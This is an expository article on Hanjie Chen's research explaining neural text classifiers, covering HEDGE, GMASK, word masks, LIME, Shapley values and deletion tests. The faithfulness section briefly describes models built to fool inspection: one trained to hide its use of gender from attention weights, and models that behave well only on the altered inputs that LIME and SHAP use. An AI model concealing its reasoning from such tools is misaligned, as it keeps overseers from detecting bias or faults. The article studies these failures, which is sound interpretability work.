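# Hanjie Chen's 2023 dissertation on explaining and improving neural text classifiers

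## What the dissertation is about

*Neural Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing* is the doctoral dissertation of Hanjie Chen, a computer scientist who studies how to explain the behaviour of language models. Chen's CV lists a PhD in computer science at the University of Virginia from August 2018 to May 2023, with Yangfeng Ji as advisor. Chen then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins University before joining the faculty of Rice University. This account is based on the papers Chen published around the time of the doctorate, not on the thesis itself.

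Most of those papers concern neural text classifiers. A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of several labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Neural classifiers are accurate, but it is hard to tell why they chose a given label. In this research, an explanation, also called an "interpretation", identifies which parts of an input led a model to its prediction.

In *Bridging Humans and Machines*, a talk at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in February 2023, Chen divided the work into three phases of a model's development. During training, a developer can make the model's behaviour easier to interpret. During testing, explanations can show how the model reached each decision. During debugging, a developer can use explanations to diagnose faults such as a lack of robustness. Chen's main papers fit this division fairly well. Word masks, which are learned gates that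 let a word's representation through to the classifier or block it, belong to training. Hierarchical explanations, which score phrases as well as single words, belong to testing. A study of adversarial training, in which the model learns from texts altered to make it misclassify them, belongs to debugging.

The dissertation's unifying thesis is that explanations should help diagnose and improve models, as well as inform the people who use them. Developers should therefore use explanations at every stage, not only once the model is finished. For this to work, the explanations must describe the model accurately, and that accuracy is difficult to achieve and to check.

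### From words to a label

A neural text classifier first replaces each word with a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The network then combines the embeddings into a representation of the whole text. A final layer converts this representation into a probability for each label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

Three kinds of network recur in Chen's experiments:

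- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a running summary after each one.
- A CNN (convolutional neural network) applies filters to short windows of neighbouring words, three to five at a time in Chen's versions.
- BERT is a larger network, pretrained on general text and then adjusted to the task, whose 12 layers repeatedly update each word's vector using the vectors of the other words.

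Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, trained an LSTM, a CNN and BERT on two collections of film reviews. On single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the LSTM labelled 84.2% correctly, the CNN 85.0% and BERT 92.4%. On the longer reviews in the IMDB collection, the figures were 87.0%, 90.1% and 93.0%.

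None of these models outputs reasons for its predictions. In a decision tree, an older kind of classifier, every branching point is a rule that a person can read. A unit in a neural network has no such readily understood meaning, and by the final layer many nonlinear steps have mixed the contributions of the separate words. In these experiments the most accurate model also had the most layers between the words and the label.

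### Explaining a finished model, or training a clearer one

One response is to leave the model unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's 2021 survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, lists practical advantages of such methods: they cannot harm the model's accuracy, they often work on many kinds of model, and investigators can apply them after something has gone wrong. The survey also reports a common objection, that there may be no good reason to expect an accurate explanation of a model that nobody designed to be explained.

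The alternative is to build interpretability into the model. This usually means designing a special architecture for the task, which is laborious, and the result must still be checked for interpretability. In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) instead kept the main architecture and changed the input layer and the training. They hypothesized that two networks with similar design and accuracy can still differ in how interpretable they are.

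Chen and Ji illustrate it with two classifiers, A and B, that both correctly label the sentences "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" and "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling". They applied a post-hoc method to each sentence and marked the three words with the highest scores. For model B, these included "clever" and "gimmicky", the words a human reader would point to, so B's explanations were easier to follow than A's. Since they used the same method on both models, the difference probably lies in the models. But the method may instead describe B more accurately than A, and we can't rule that out from the marked words alone.

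### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to make its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces the reader. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If a researcher instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answers as the explanation, it would be entirely plausible but contain no information about the model.

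An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but wrong. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Pruthi's team on attention weights, which are numbers inside some networks that control how much each word's vector contributes to the next step. People often read a high weight as a sign that the word mattered. The team trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Someone inspecting the weights would have concluded that the model had no gender bias, and might have deployed it for that reason.

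An implausible explanation is ambiguous too. Suppose an explanation indicates that a sentiment classifier relied on "the" and "a" and ignored "awesome". Either the classifier has learned a chance pattern in its training data, or the classifier is fine and the explanation is wrong. A developer who wants to use explanations to repair models has to know which, because in the second case the model doesn't need repair.

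### LIME and Shapley values

Most of the explanations in Chen's papers are attribution scores, which indicate how much each word or phrase contributed to the prediction. Two standard ways of computing them are LIME and Shapley values. Both change the classifier's input and record its output, so they need no access to the inside of the network.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The procedure for a text goes as follows. LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that estimates the classifier's probability from the presence or absence of each word, with copies close to the original counting for more. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In symbols,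 the fitting step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the original text, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of which words the copy retains, $f$ the classifier's probability and $g$ the linear estimate. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A cap on the number of words with non-zero scores keeps the explanation short.

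Ribeiro and colleagues also provide a good early case for using explanations to diagnose classifiers. Their classifier, which was not neural, sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that for one message the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, and the held-out accuracy did not reveal this because the held-out messages had the same quirk. Removing the message headers would not have fixed the problem, since the classifier also picked up the names of prolific posters.

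Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the original text, because there may be no linear model that describes it well. The choice of weights is also somewhat arbitrary.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are words and the payoff is the model's output. One imagines adding the words one at a time, notes how much the output changes when a given word arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival. The formula for word $i$ is

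$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is a set of words that are already present, and $f(S)$ is the output with only those words present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

Chen, Zheng and Ji use the negative review "a waste of good performance" as an example. The probabilities below are invented. To keep the calculation short, only "waste" and "good" count as players, and the other three words stay in place.

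| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" (invented) |
|---|---|
| a waste of good performance | 0.85 |
| a waste of performance | 0.90 |
| a of good performance | 0.20 |
| a of performance | 0.50 |

Adding "waste" first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.40. Adding it after "good" raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.85, a change of 0.65. The Shapley value of "waste" is the average of these two changes, 0.525. For "good", the changes are −0.30 and −0.05, which average −0.175. Adding both Shapley values to the starting probability of 0.50 gives 0.85, the probability for the full review.

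This additive property is called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined it with two more requirements. An absent feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. They proved that if a prediction is explained as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy all three requirements. LIME with its usual weights doesn't satisfy them all, but Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make a LIME-style regression recover the Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

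The theorem is less decisive than it may sound, because it assumes a way of representing a missing word. Chen, Zheng and Ji use a neutral padding symbol, which is common practice, but a classifier may never have seen sentences with padding in place of words during training. Madsen and colleagues count this dependence on altered inputs as a major disadvantage of SHAP, and note that it allows deception. Someone can build a model that behaves well on altered inputs and badly on real ones, and neither LIME nor SHAP will reveal the bad behavior.

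Another difficulty is that the exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words. A 19-word sentence, about the average length in the SST data, has 524,288 subsets, and IMDB reviews average 268 words, so in practice people use approximations.

A single score for each word also hides how the word's effect depends on the other words. In the invented example, "good" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.30 on its own but by only 0.05 once "waste" is there. The Shapley value of −0.175 is the average of these two effects and describes neither situation. Chen's hierarchical explanations are meant to show this dependence.

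### The deletion test

To measure faithfulness, Chen, Zheng and Ji delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's confidence drops. If the words really mattered to the prediction, the drop should be large. The measure is called AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl\{p(\hat{y}\mid x_i)-p(\hat{y}\mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\Bigr\}$$

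Here $N$ is the number of test texts, $\hat{y}$ is the label the model predicted for the text, $x_i$ is the original text, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is the same text with the top-scored $k$ per cent of its words removed. Higher values are better.

This example reuses the invented numbers from the table. The review has five words, so with $k=20$ the test deletes one. If an explanation ranks "waste" first, deleting that word lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.20, a drop of 0.65. If an explanation ranks "good" first, the deletion raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.90, which counts as −0.05. If the method that ranked "waste" first scored 0.15 on another review, its AOPC over the two reviews would be 0.40.

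The test does not use human judgement of the explanation, which is right for a measure of faithfulness, since people do not know in advance what the model used. It also does not use the correct label, so it applies equally to the model's mistakes. However, it requires a ranking of words. For explanations written as sentences, Chen and co-authors proposed a separate measure, REV, which scores how much information the sentence adds beyond the input and the label.

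Lyu and colleagues are still wary of deletion tests. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical text like "a of good performance", and the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, whether or not the word was important. Evidence from image classification supports this concern. When researchers removed the supposedly important parts of images and retrained the models on what was left, the models still reached decent accuracy with 90% of the input gone. The large drops seen without retraining may therefore be due in large part to the strangeness of the damaged images. Comparing two explanation methods on the same classifier reduces the problem somewhat, because both delete the same share of words, but one method may still tend to pick words whose removal does more damage to the grammar.

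Another objection is that the test favours some explanation methods over others. Leave-one-out, one of the simplest methods, scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word alone is deleted. It therefore gets the best possible result by construction when the test deletes a single word. With more deletions, the best result is no longer guaranteed, because deleting words one at a time can miss their joint effects, but AOPC still favours methods that define importance as the effect of deletion.

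## Explaining the predictions of a trained classifier

A list of important words works badly for a phrase such as "not bad", because each word leans negative on its own but together they are mild praise. The difference between the words' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects is called a feature interaction.

Chen, Zheng and Ji compared how BERT and an LSTM classified a positive film review containing the words "not a bad". BERT classified it correctly, but the LSTM labelled it negative. According to their analysis, BERT treated "not a bad" as a positive unit, whereas the LSTM did not combine "not" with "bad" and relied on the negative word. A list of important words could show that "bad" mattered to the LSTM, but not that the model had failed to combine it with "not".

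Their method, HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), scores phrases of every length and arranges them in a tree.

### How HEDGE divides a text

HEDGE starts with the whole text as a single span and cuts it where the two sides interact least. It then finds the next weakest interaction across all the current spans and cuts there. After $n-1$ cuts, a text of $n$ words is split into single words. HEDGE scores each new span as it is created.

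The measure of interaction is the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values from single players to pairs. For the two sides $a$ and $b$ of a possible cut, it is

$$\phi(a,b)=\frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{S\subseteq R}\binom{r}{|S|}^{-1}\gamma(a,b,S)$$

$$\gamma(a,b,S)=f(S\cup\{a,b\})-f(S\cup\{a\})-f(S\cup\{b\})+f(S)$$

Here $f(S)$ is the probability of the predicted label when the classifier sees only the spans in $S$, with padding symbols in place of everything else. If the two sides contribute independently, $\gamma$ is zero. $R$ contains $r$ neighbouring spans. The formula averages $\gamma$ over the sets of neighbours of each size, and then over the sizes. Including every span in the text would take an exponential number of model runs, so the authors use only two neighbours, assuming that words interact mostly with nearby words.

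The importance of a span $s$ is simpler:

$$\psi(s)=f_{\hat y}(s)-\max_{y'\neq\hat y}f_{y'}(s)$$

The classifier is run on the span alone, and the score is its output for the predicted label $\hat y$ minus its highest output for any other label. A negative score means that the classifier would give the span by itself a different label.

The following probabilities, for the review "honestly not bad", are invented.

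| Words the classifier sees | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| honestly not bad | 0.80 |
| not bad | 0.78 |
| honestly not | 0.35 |
| honestly bad | 0.09 |
| honestly | 0.52 |
| not | 0.36 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| none | 0.50 |

Cutting after "honestly" gives an interaction of 0.80 − 0.52 − 0.78 + 0.50 = 0. Cutting after "not" gives 0.80 − 0.35 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.85. HEDGE therefore cuts after "honestly" and leaves "not bad" whole until the last step. With two labels, the importance score is twice the probability minus one. "Not bad" gets 0.56, "honestly" 0.04, "not" −0.28 and "bad" −0.80, so the tree shows two negative words forming a positive phrase.

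One questionable detail of the formula is that HEDGE cuts where the interaction score is lowest, which is not always where it is closest to zero. Two near-synonyms such as "great" and "wonderful" can have a clearly negative interaction, because the second adds little once the first is there. HEDGE would separate them early, as if they did not interact.

Chen, Zheng and Ji also tried building the tree from the bottom up, by merging the spans that interact most, but this worked less well. For "a waste of good performance", the merging version did not connect "waste" with "good" until the top of the tree, while the cutting version found "waste of good" as a phrase. They attribute the worse results to estimation errors, which are largest at the lowest level because it has the most spans, and which each merge passes upwards.

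### The tests of HEDGE

The main test measured AOPC, the average fall in the predicted label's probability after the top-scored 20% of words were deleted. It used the SST test sentences and 2,000 IMDB reviews. The table shows results for HEDGE and four of its competitors. SampleShapley estimates Shapley values by random sampling.

| Method | SST: LSTM | SST: CNN | SST: BERT | IMDB: LSTM | IMDB: CNN | IMDB: BERT |
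|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |

HEDGE came first in every column, though its lead over SampleShapley was only 0.007 to 0.056. SampleShapley needed about 200 times as much computation. HEDGE also led on a log-odds measure, which replaces the top words with padding instead of deleting them.

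Both measures use only the single-word scores at the bottom of the tree, so neither tests whether the phrases are right. In the invented example, "honestly" ranks first in the bottom row, but deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.02, while deleting "not" would lower it by 0.71. HEDGE would therefore fail the deletion test on a phrase that its tree explains well.

To test the phrases, the authors introduced a cohesion score. They scattered the words of the top-scored span at random through the rest of the text and measured the average fall in the model's confidence over 100 shuffles. For the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, slightly higher than the 0.015 and 0.038 for agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), an earlier method that builds its tree by merging. HEDGE's phrases for BERT scored much higher, at 0.124 and 0.103, which the authors take as a sign that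 BERT makes more use of context.

The human evaluation used nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and 100 IMDB reviews. The workers saw each review with the word or phrase that each method scored highest, and either guessed whether the model had answered "positive" or "negative" or declined to guess. For the LSTM, the share of guesses that matched the model's prediction was 0.89 with HEDGE, 0.85 with LIME, 0.82 with leave-one-out, 0.78 with SampleShapley, 0.68 with ACD and 0.56 with Kernel SHAP.

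These figures are hard to interpret. The workers could read the review, and the LSTM was right on 87% of IMDB reviews, so a worker who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would match the model about 87% of the time. The wide spread between methods suggests that the workers paid attention to the explanations. But HEDGE could show them up to five words where LIME showed one, and a longer phrase makes the prediction easier to guess even if the explanation isn't faithful to the model. The share of matches fell to 0.75 with HEDGE's explanations of BERT, the most accurate of the three models, which Chen and her coauthors suggest may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

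### Distant words and long waits

HEDGE can only form phrases from adjacent words. *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this restriction does not suit models like BERT, which compare all the words of a text in parallel. In one of its examples, a review's positive message depends on "courage" and "is inspiring", which are not next to each other.

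Their alternative starts from single words and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most, wherever they are in the text. Two groups interact strongly if removing either one changes the other's attribution score greatly, up or down. Any word-level attribution method can be used to compute the scores. The results are harder to read because scattered groups do not fit into a tree diagram, so each row of the display shows only the newest group.

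Ju and colleagues also re-tested HEDGE on BERT and SST sentences, again deleting 20% of the words. HEDGE scored 0.441, leave-one-out 0.420 and LIME 0.558. The first two scores are close to those in the original paper, but LIME scored only 0.134 there. The earlier experiment probably used LIME settings that suited BERT poorly. If so, HEDGE's large lead over LIME on BERT was an artifact of those settings. Their new method scored 0.563 when built on leave-one-out and 0.619 when built on LIME.

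Restricting the new method to adjacent words made it consistently worse, which supports the objection. However, merging words at random also did slightly better on SST than not merging, so some of the gain may come from deleting words in groups, regardless of which words are grouped.

HEDGE is also slow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE* (the lead author is Qian Chen, not Hanjie Chen), found that it took an average of 70 seconds to build a tree for a Yelp review, while their own method took about two. Their method maps the words into a curved space in which distances reflect meaning and grammar, then joins them with an algorithm similar to the one for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. It can combine words that are far apart in the text, but it requires training the mapping first.

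On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, this method scored 0.352 in the deletion test, against 0.134 for HEDGE. Its word score depends mainly on how much the probability falls when one word is missing, which is what the test measures. HEDGE beat the leave-one-out version of Ju's method here, 0.134 to 0.117, but lost to it on SST. The ranking of these methods depends on the data and the set-up.

In *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that people will stop using explanations that arrive too late. Their method, HETSG, first finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction of the interaction, so it doesn't have to check every word interaction. In experiments on six datasets and three models, HETSG was faster than the earlier methods and produced competitive explanations.

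Large language models take even more computation to explain, because their inputs are longer. *SPEX* (2025) raised the practical limit for interaction explanations from about 20 inputs to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but it still needed tens of thousands of model runs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut that number by a factor of ten. They observed that when a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too. This partly supports explaining models hierarchically, though not considering only adjacent words.

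### Word groups across two sentences

The restriction to neighbours is most damaging when the input is a pair of sentences. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair from the experiments, one sentence describes a man playing "an electric guitar on stage" and the other a man playing "banjo on the floor". "Guitar" contradicts "banjo", but no phrase contains both words. Scoring every pair of words would find the link, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

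Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, avoid this by sorting words into groups and learning how important each group is. Their method, GMASK, gives each word a probability of belonging to each group, and each group a probability of selection. At every step it draws a group for each word, then selects one group, blocks all the other words and runs the classifier on what remains. It adjusts the probabilities so that the classifier repeats its original prediction more often. The classifier itself does not change. In symbols, GMASK minimises

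$$\mathcal L_{ce}(y,\tilde y)-\lambda_1(H_1+H_2)+\lambda_2H_G$$

The first term penalises a mismatch between the original prediction $y$ and the prediction $\tilde y$ from the selected words. The entropies $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how evenly each sentence's words are spread over the groups, and $H_G$ measures how evenly the selection probability is spread. Training therefore distributes both sentences across all the groups and concentrates the selection probability on one or a few of them. The authors used $\lambda_1=10$ and $\lambda_2=1$. To save time, they first picked ten promising words with a simpler mask that treats each word separately.

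A word's final score is

$$\theta_i=\sum_g p_i(g)\,q(g)$$

where $p_i(g)$ is the probability that word $i$ belongs to group $g$ and $q(g)$ is the group's selection probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two groups with selection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If "banjo" belongs to the first with probability 0.8, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If "man" belongs to it with probability 0.1, its score is 0.18.

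The experiments covered one inference dataset (e-SNLI) and three datasets of possible paraphrases (Quora, QQP and MRPC). This version of AOPC averages over the removal of up to ten words. For BERT, GMASK beat LIME, the separate-word mask and two other methods on all four datasets:

| Dataset | GMASK | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.319 | 0.310 |
| Quora | 0.309 | 0.232 |
| QQP | 0.181 | 0.144 |
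| MRPC | 0.200 | 0.130 |

For an older attention-based model, GMASK led narrowly on e-SNLI and Quora and lost on QQP and MRPC. Chen concludes that BERT tends to rely on correlations between words. She also tested whether the selected words were enough by themselves. Given only GMASK's top four words, BERT repeated its original prediction about 80% of the time on every dataset except MRPC.

GMASK is designed to spread the words of each sentence across the groups, so two words being in the same group is weak evidence that the model connects them. The final output is again one score per word and doesn't show the links between words.

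In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested whether explicitly linking the two sentences improves explanations in sentence-pair tasks. They compared scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on two such tasks. Removing the top single words changed predictions most often, but keeping the top phrase pairs preserved predictions best. Phrase pairs also helped a second model most in learning to predict the first model's answers. They did not test GMASK, but their results suggest that a deletion test alone undervalues explanations that connect the two sentences.

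### Deletion tests on unnatural text

All these methods and most of their tests feed the classifier damaged text. The usual objection is that the damage itself may lower the model's confidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. For a given trained model, removing the word clearly caused the drop in confidence, though it is unclear what the drop means. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting values of the weights.

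One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which the model never saw while training on the task. Yet every explanation compares the model's output for the real word with its output for that symbol.

Their remedy is to train models on damaged text too, by adding a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged inputs. It also changed the scores of the explanations. On BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the confidence of ordinary models by 52 points and that of the specially trained models by 36.

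Hase and colleagues also found that random search, which tries random sets of words and reports the set that scores best on the test, did surprisingly well. When the test was whether the selected words alone preserved the prediction, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. So a method can score well by optimizing the measure directly. Hase and colleagues accept this for the specially trained models, where they trust the measure more.

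A developer with a finished model would have to retrain it to use this remedy. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead fine-tune a copy on randomly damaged inputs and limit the damage during the test to what the copy has seen. Because the damage is random, they avoid a flaw in the older remove-and-retrain approach, where the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. To check their measure, they degraded an explanation method by known amounts, so they knew the correct ranking of the degraded versions. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text.

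Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, reply that the fine-tuned copy is not the model that people use. They leave the model unchanged, keep the 20% of words that each explanation scores highest, and either delete the rest or replace them with words from other texts. They then compare each explanation's words with 50 random sets of the same size. An explanation "wins" when its words preserve the prediction better than a random set does.

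They tested seven language models on four English datasets. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, explanations from attention weights won 86.4% of comparisons when words were deleted but only 42.6%, worse than chance, when words were replaced. On long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave the higher percentage. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method did worse than random words, which a raw deletion score would not have shown. Most of these combinations used gradient scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector.

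There may be no neutral way to remove a word, since even replacement words can carry information about the label. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for images, where the substitutes that remove the most information also make the image least natural.

This matters for HEDGE because its leads were small. In Ju's re-test on SST, HEDGE scored 0.467 and L-Shapley, a faster approximation of Shapley values, scored 0.410 when padding replaced the top words. When the researchers deleted the words instead, L-Shapley scored higher, 0.456 to 0.441.

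## Training a classifier so that it is easier to explain

The methods above all leave the classifier as it is. If a film-review classifier relies on "plot" and "of", a faithful explanation has to list those words, even if they look odd. Chen's other approach changes the training so that the classifier relies on fewer, more relevant words.

Chen's classifiers are still ordinary neural networks, with an extra layer or some extra training data. They are not transparent like a decision tree, so people still need LIME or a similar method to explain their predictions. "Easier to explain" means that these methods give better explanations, so the claim depends on how one measures "better".

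Other researchers had already trained models to rely on words that people marked as important. That requires annotations, and Chen and Ji warn that it can reduce accuracy, because the words people mark are not always the ones a model needs.

### Removing the sentiment words

Chen and Ji (2019) made an early attempt in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, using a word list instead of annotations. They deleted the listed sentiment words from training reviews and gave the shortened reviews a new label, AUG, meaning neither positive nor negative. For example, "michel piccoli's moving performance is this films reason for being" became "michel piccoli's this films reason for being". The classifier has to use the deleted words to tell the two versions apart. At test time, it ignores the AUG label and chooses between positive and negative.

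Another version, which needs no list, runs an attack program that swaps words for synonyms until the classifier changes its prediction, and then deletes the words the program swapped. This could work for tasks other than sentiment, but the attack is slow and also picks out words like "film".

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. To assess the explanations, the authors counted how often the sentiment of LIME's top words matched the prediction. An explanation with no sentiment counted as a match if the prediction was wrong. For a CNN, deleting listed words raised the share of matches from 0.65 to 0.70 on SST and from 0.76 to 0.80 on IMDB. This automatic score is partly circular because it uses the same word list as the training. However, the version without the list also improved the score, and when seven graduate students judged the explanations, the share on SST rose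 from 0.85 to 0.92. These results are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

### How word masks work

Variational word masks, or VMASK, do without the list. Chen and Ji insert a layer of gates directly after the word embeddings. Each gate either passes a word's embedding on unchanged or replaces it with zeros:

$$Z_t=R_{x_t}\,\mathbf{x}_t,\qquad R_{x_t}\in\{0,1\}$$

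Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the embedding of word $x_t$ and $R_{x_t}$ is its gate. During training the gates open and close at random. A small network, trained together with the classifier, uses each word's embedding to compute the probability that its gate is open. This probability depends on the word, not its position, so "good" has the same probability in every text.

The training goal comes from a theory called the information bottleneck:

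$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X)$$

$X$ is the original text, $Z$ is the masked text and $Y$ is the label. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. The masked text should therefore reveal as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the original text. $\beta$ sets the balance between these two goals.

Neither quantity is practical to compute directly, so the authors derive a substitute:

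$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y\mid R,x)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(R\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(R)\bigr]$$

The expectation is the average log-probability that the classifier gives the correct label $y$ when the gates open at random with their learned probabilities $q$. It is high when the words that usually get through are enough for the prediction. The KL divergence measures how far the learned probabilities are from a fixed reference $p_0$. Chen and Ji used a fair coin toss for every word as the reference, so that no word starts with an advantage. With this choice, the goal simplifies to

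$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y\mid R,x)\bigr]+\beta\,H_q(R\mid x)$$

where $H_q$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the gates. Entropy is highest when a gate opens half the time. The second term therefore pulls every gate towards one half, not towards zero, and a word moves away from one half only if the prediction improves enough to pay for it.

This makes the penalty a loose proxy for $I(Z;X)$. The penalty is smallest when every gate is at one half, but about half the words still reach the classifier then, and they carry a good deal of information about the text. VMASK therefore reduces the influence of irrelevant words more than it removes them.

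The random gates cause a technical problem. Neural networks learn by measuring how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, but a small change in a probability usually leaves a gate exactly as it was. The authors therefore use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the hard gate with a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac{e^{(\log p+s_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log p+s_1)/\tau}+e^{(\log(1-p)+s_0)/\tau}}$$

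Here $p$ is the word's probability of passing, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are random noise, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close $r$ is to 0 or 1. If $p=0.9$, $s_1=-0.5$ and $s_0=1.2$, then $r$ is 0.73 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Because $r$ changes smoothly with $p$, the network can learn $p$ in the usual way.

The table follows "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" through the layer, with invented probabilities and with the gates rounded to 0 or 1.

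| | An | exceedingly | clever | piece | of | cinema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gates in one training pass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gates in another pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplier at test time | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the first pass, the classifier receives "An clever cinema" and can easily predict "positive". In the other, it receives "exceedingly piece of" and has to guess. Over many such passes, training raises the probability for "clever". Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, so prediction has to improve by at least 0.37 times $\beta$ to make up for the loss. The probability for "of" stays at 0.5 because the word makes no difference to the label.

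At test time, the layer multiplies each embedding by the word's probability of passing instead of randomly choosing which words pass, so "clever" keeps 90% of its strength and "of" keeps half.

### Results with and without masks

Chen and Ji trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on seven datasets. Four contain reviews: IMDB, Yelp, and two versions of SST, one with two labels (SST-2) and one with five (SST-1). The others are AG News (four news topics), TREC (six types of question) and Subj (subjective or objective sentences). Masks raised accuracy in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.01 and 2.6 percentage points.

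They compared the explanations by deleting the five words that LIME or SampleShapley ranked highest and measuring AOPC, the deletion score used in the HEDGE tests. The masked classifier scored higher in 39 of 42 comparisons. The table gives the results for BERT with LIME, with AOPC in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, masked | AOPC, plain | AOPC, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
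| IMDB | 91.80 | 93.04 | 10.63 | 12.64 |
| SST-1 | 53.43 | 54.53 | 36.00 | 36.16 |
| SST-2 | 92.25 | 92.26 | 35.89 | 46.87 |
| Yelp | 96.42 | 96.80 | 6.30 | 6.49 |
| AG News | 93.59 | 94.24 | 7.00 | 8.47 |
| TREC | 96.40 | 97.00 | 59.22 | 60.37 |
| Subj | 95.10 | 96.40 | 13.08 | 17.82 |

Many of the gains are small. TREC questions average only ten words, so deleting five will probably remove the informative ones, whichever classifier is used.

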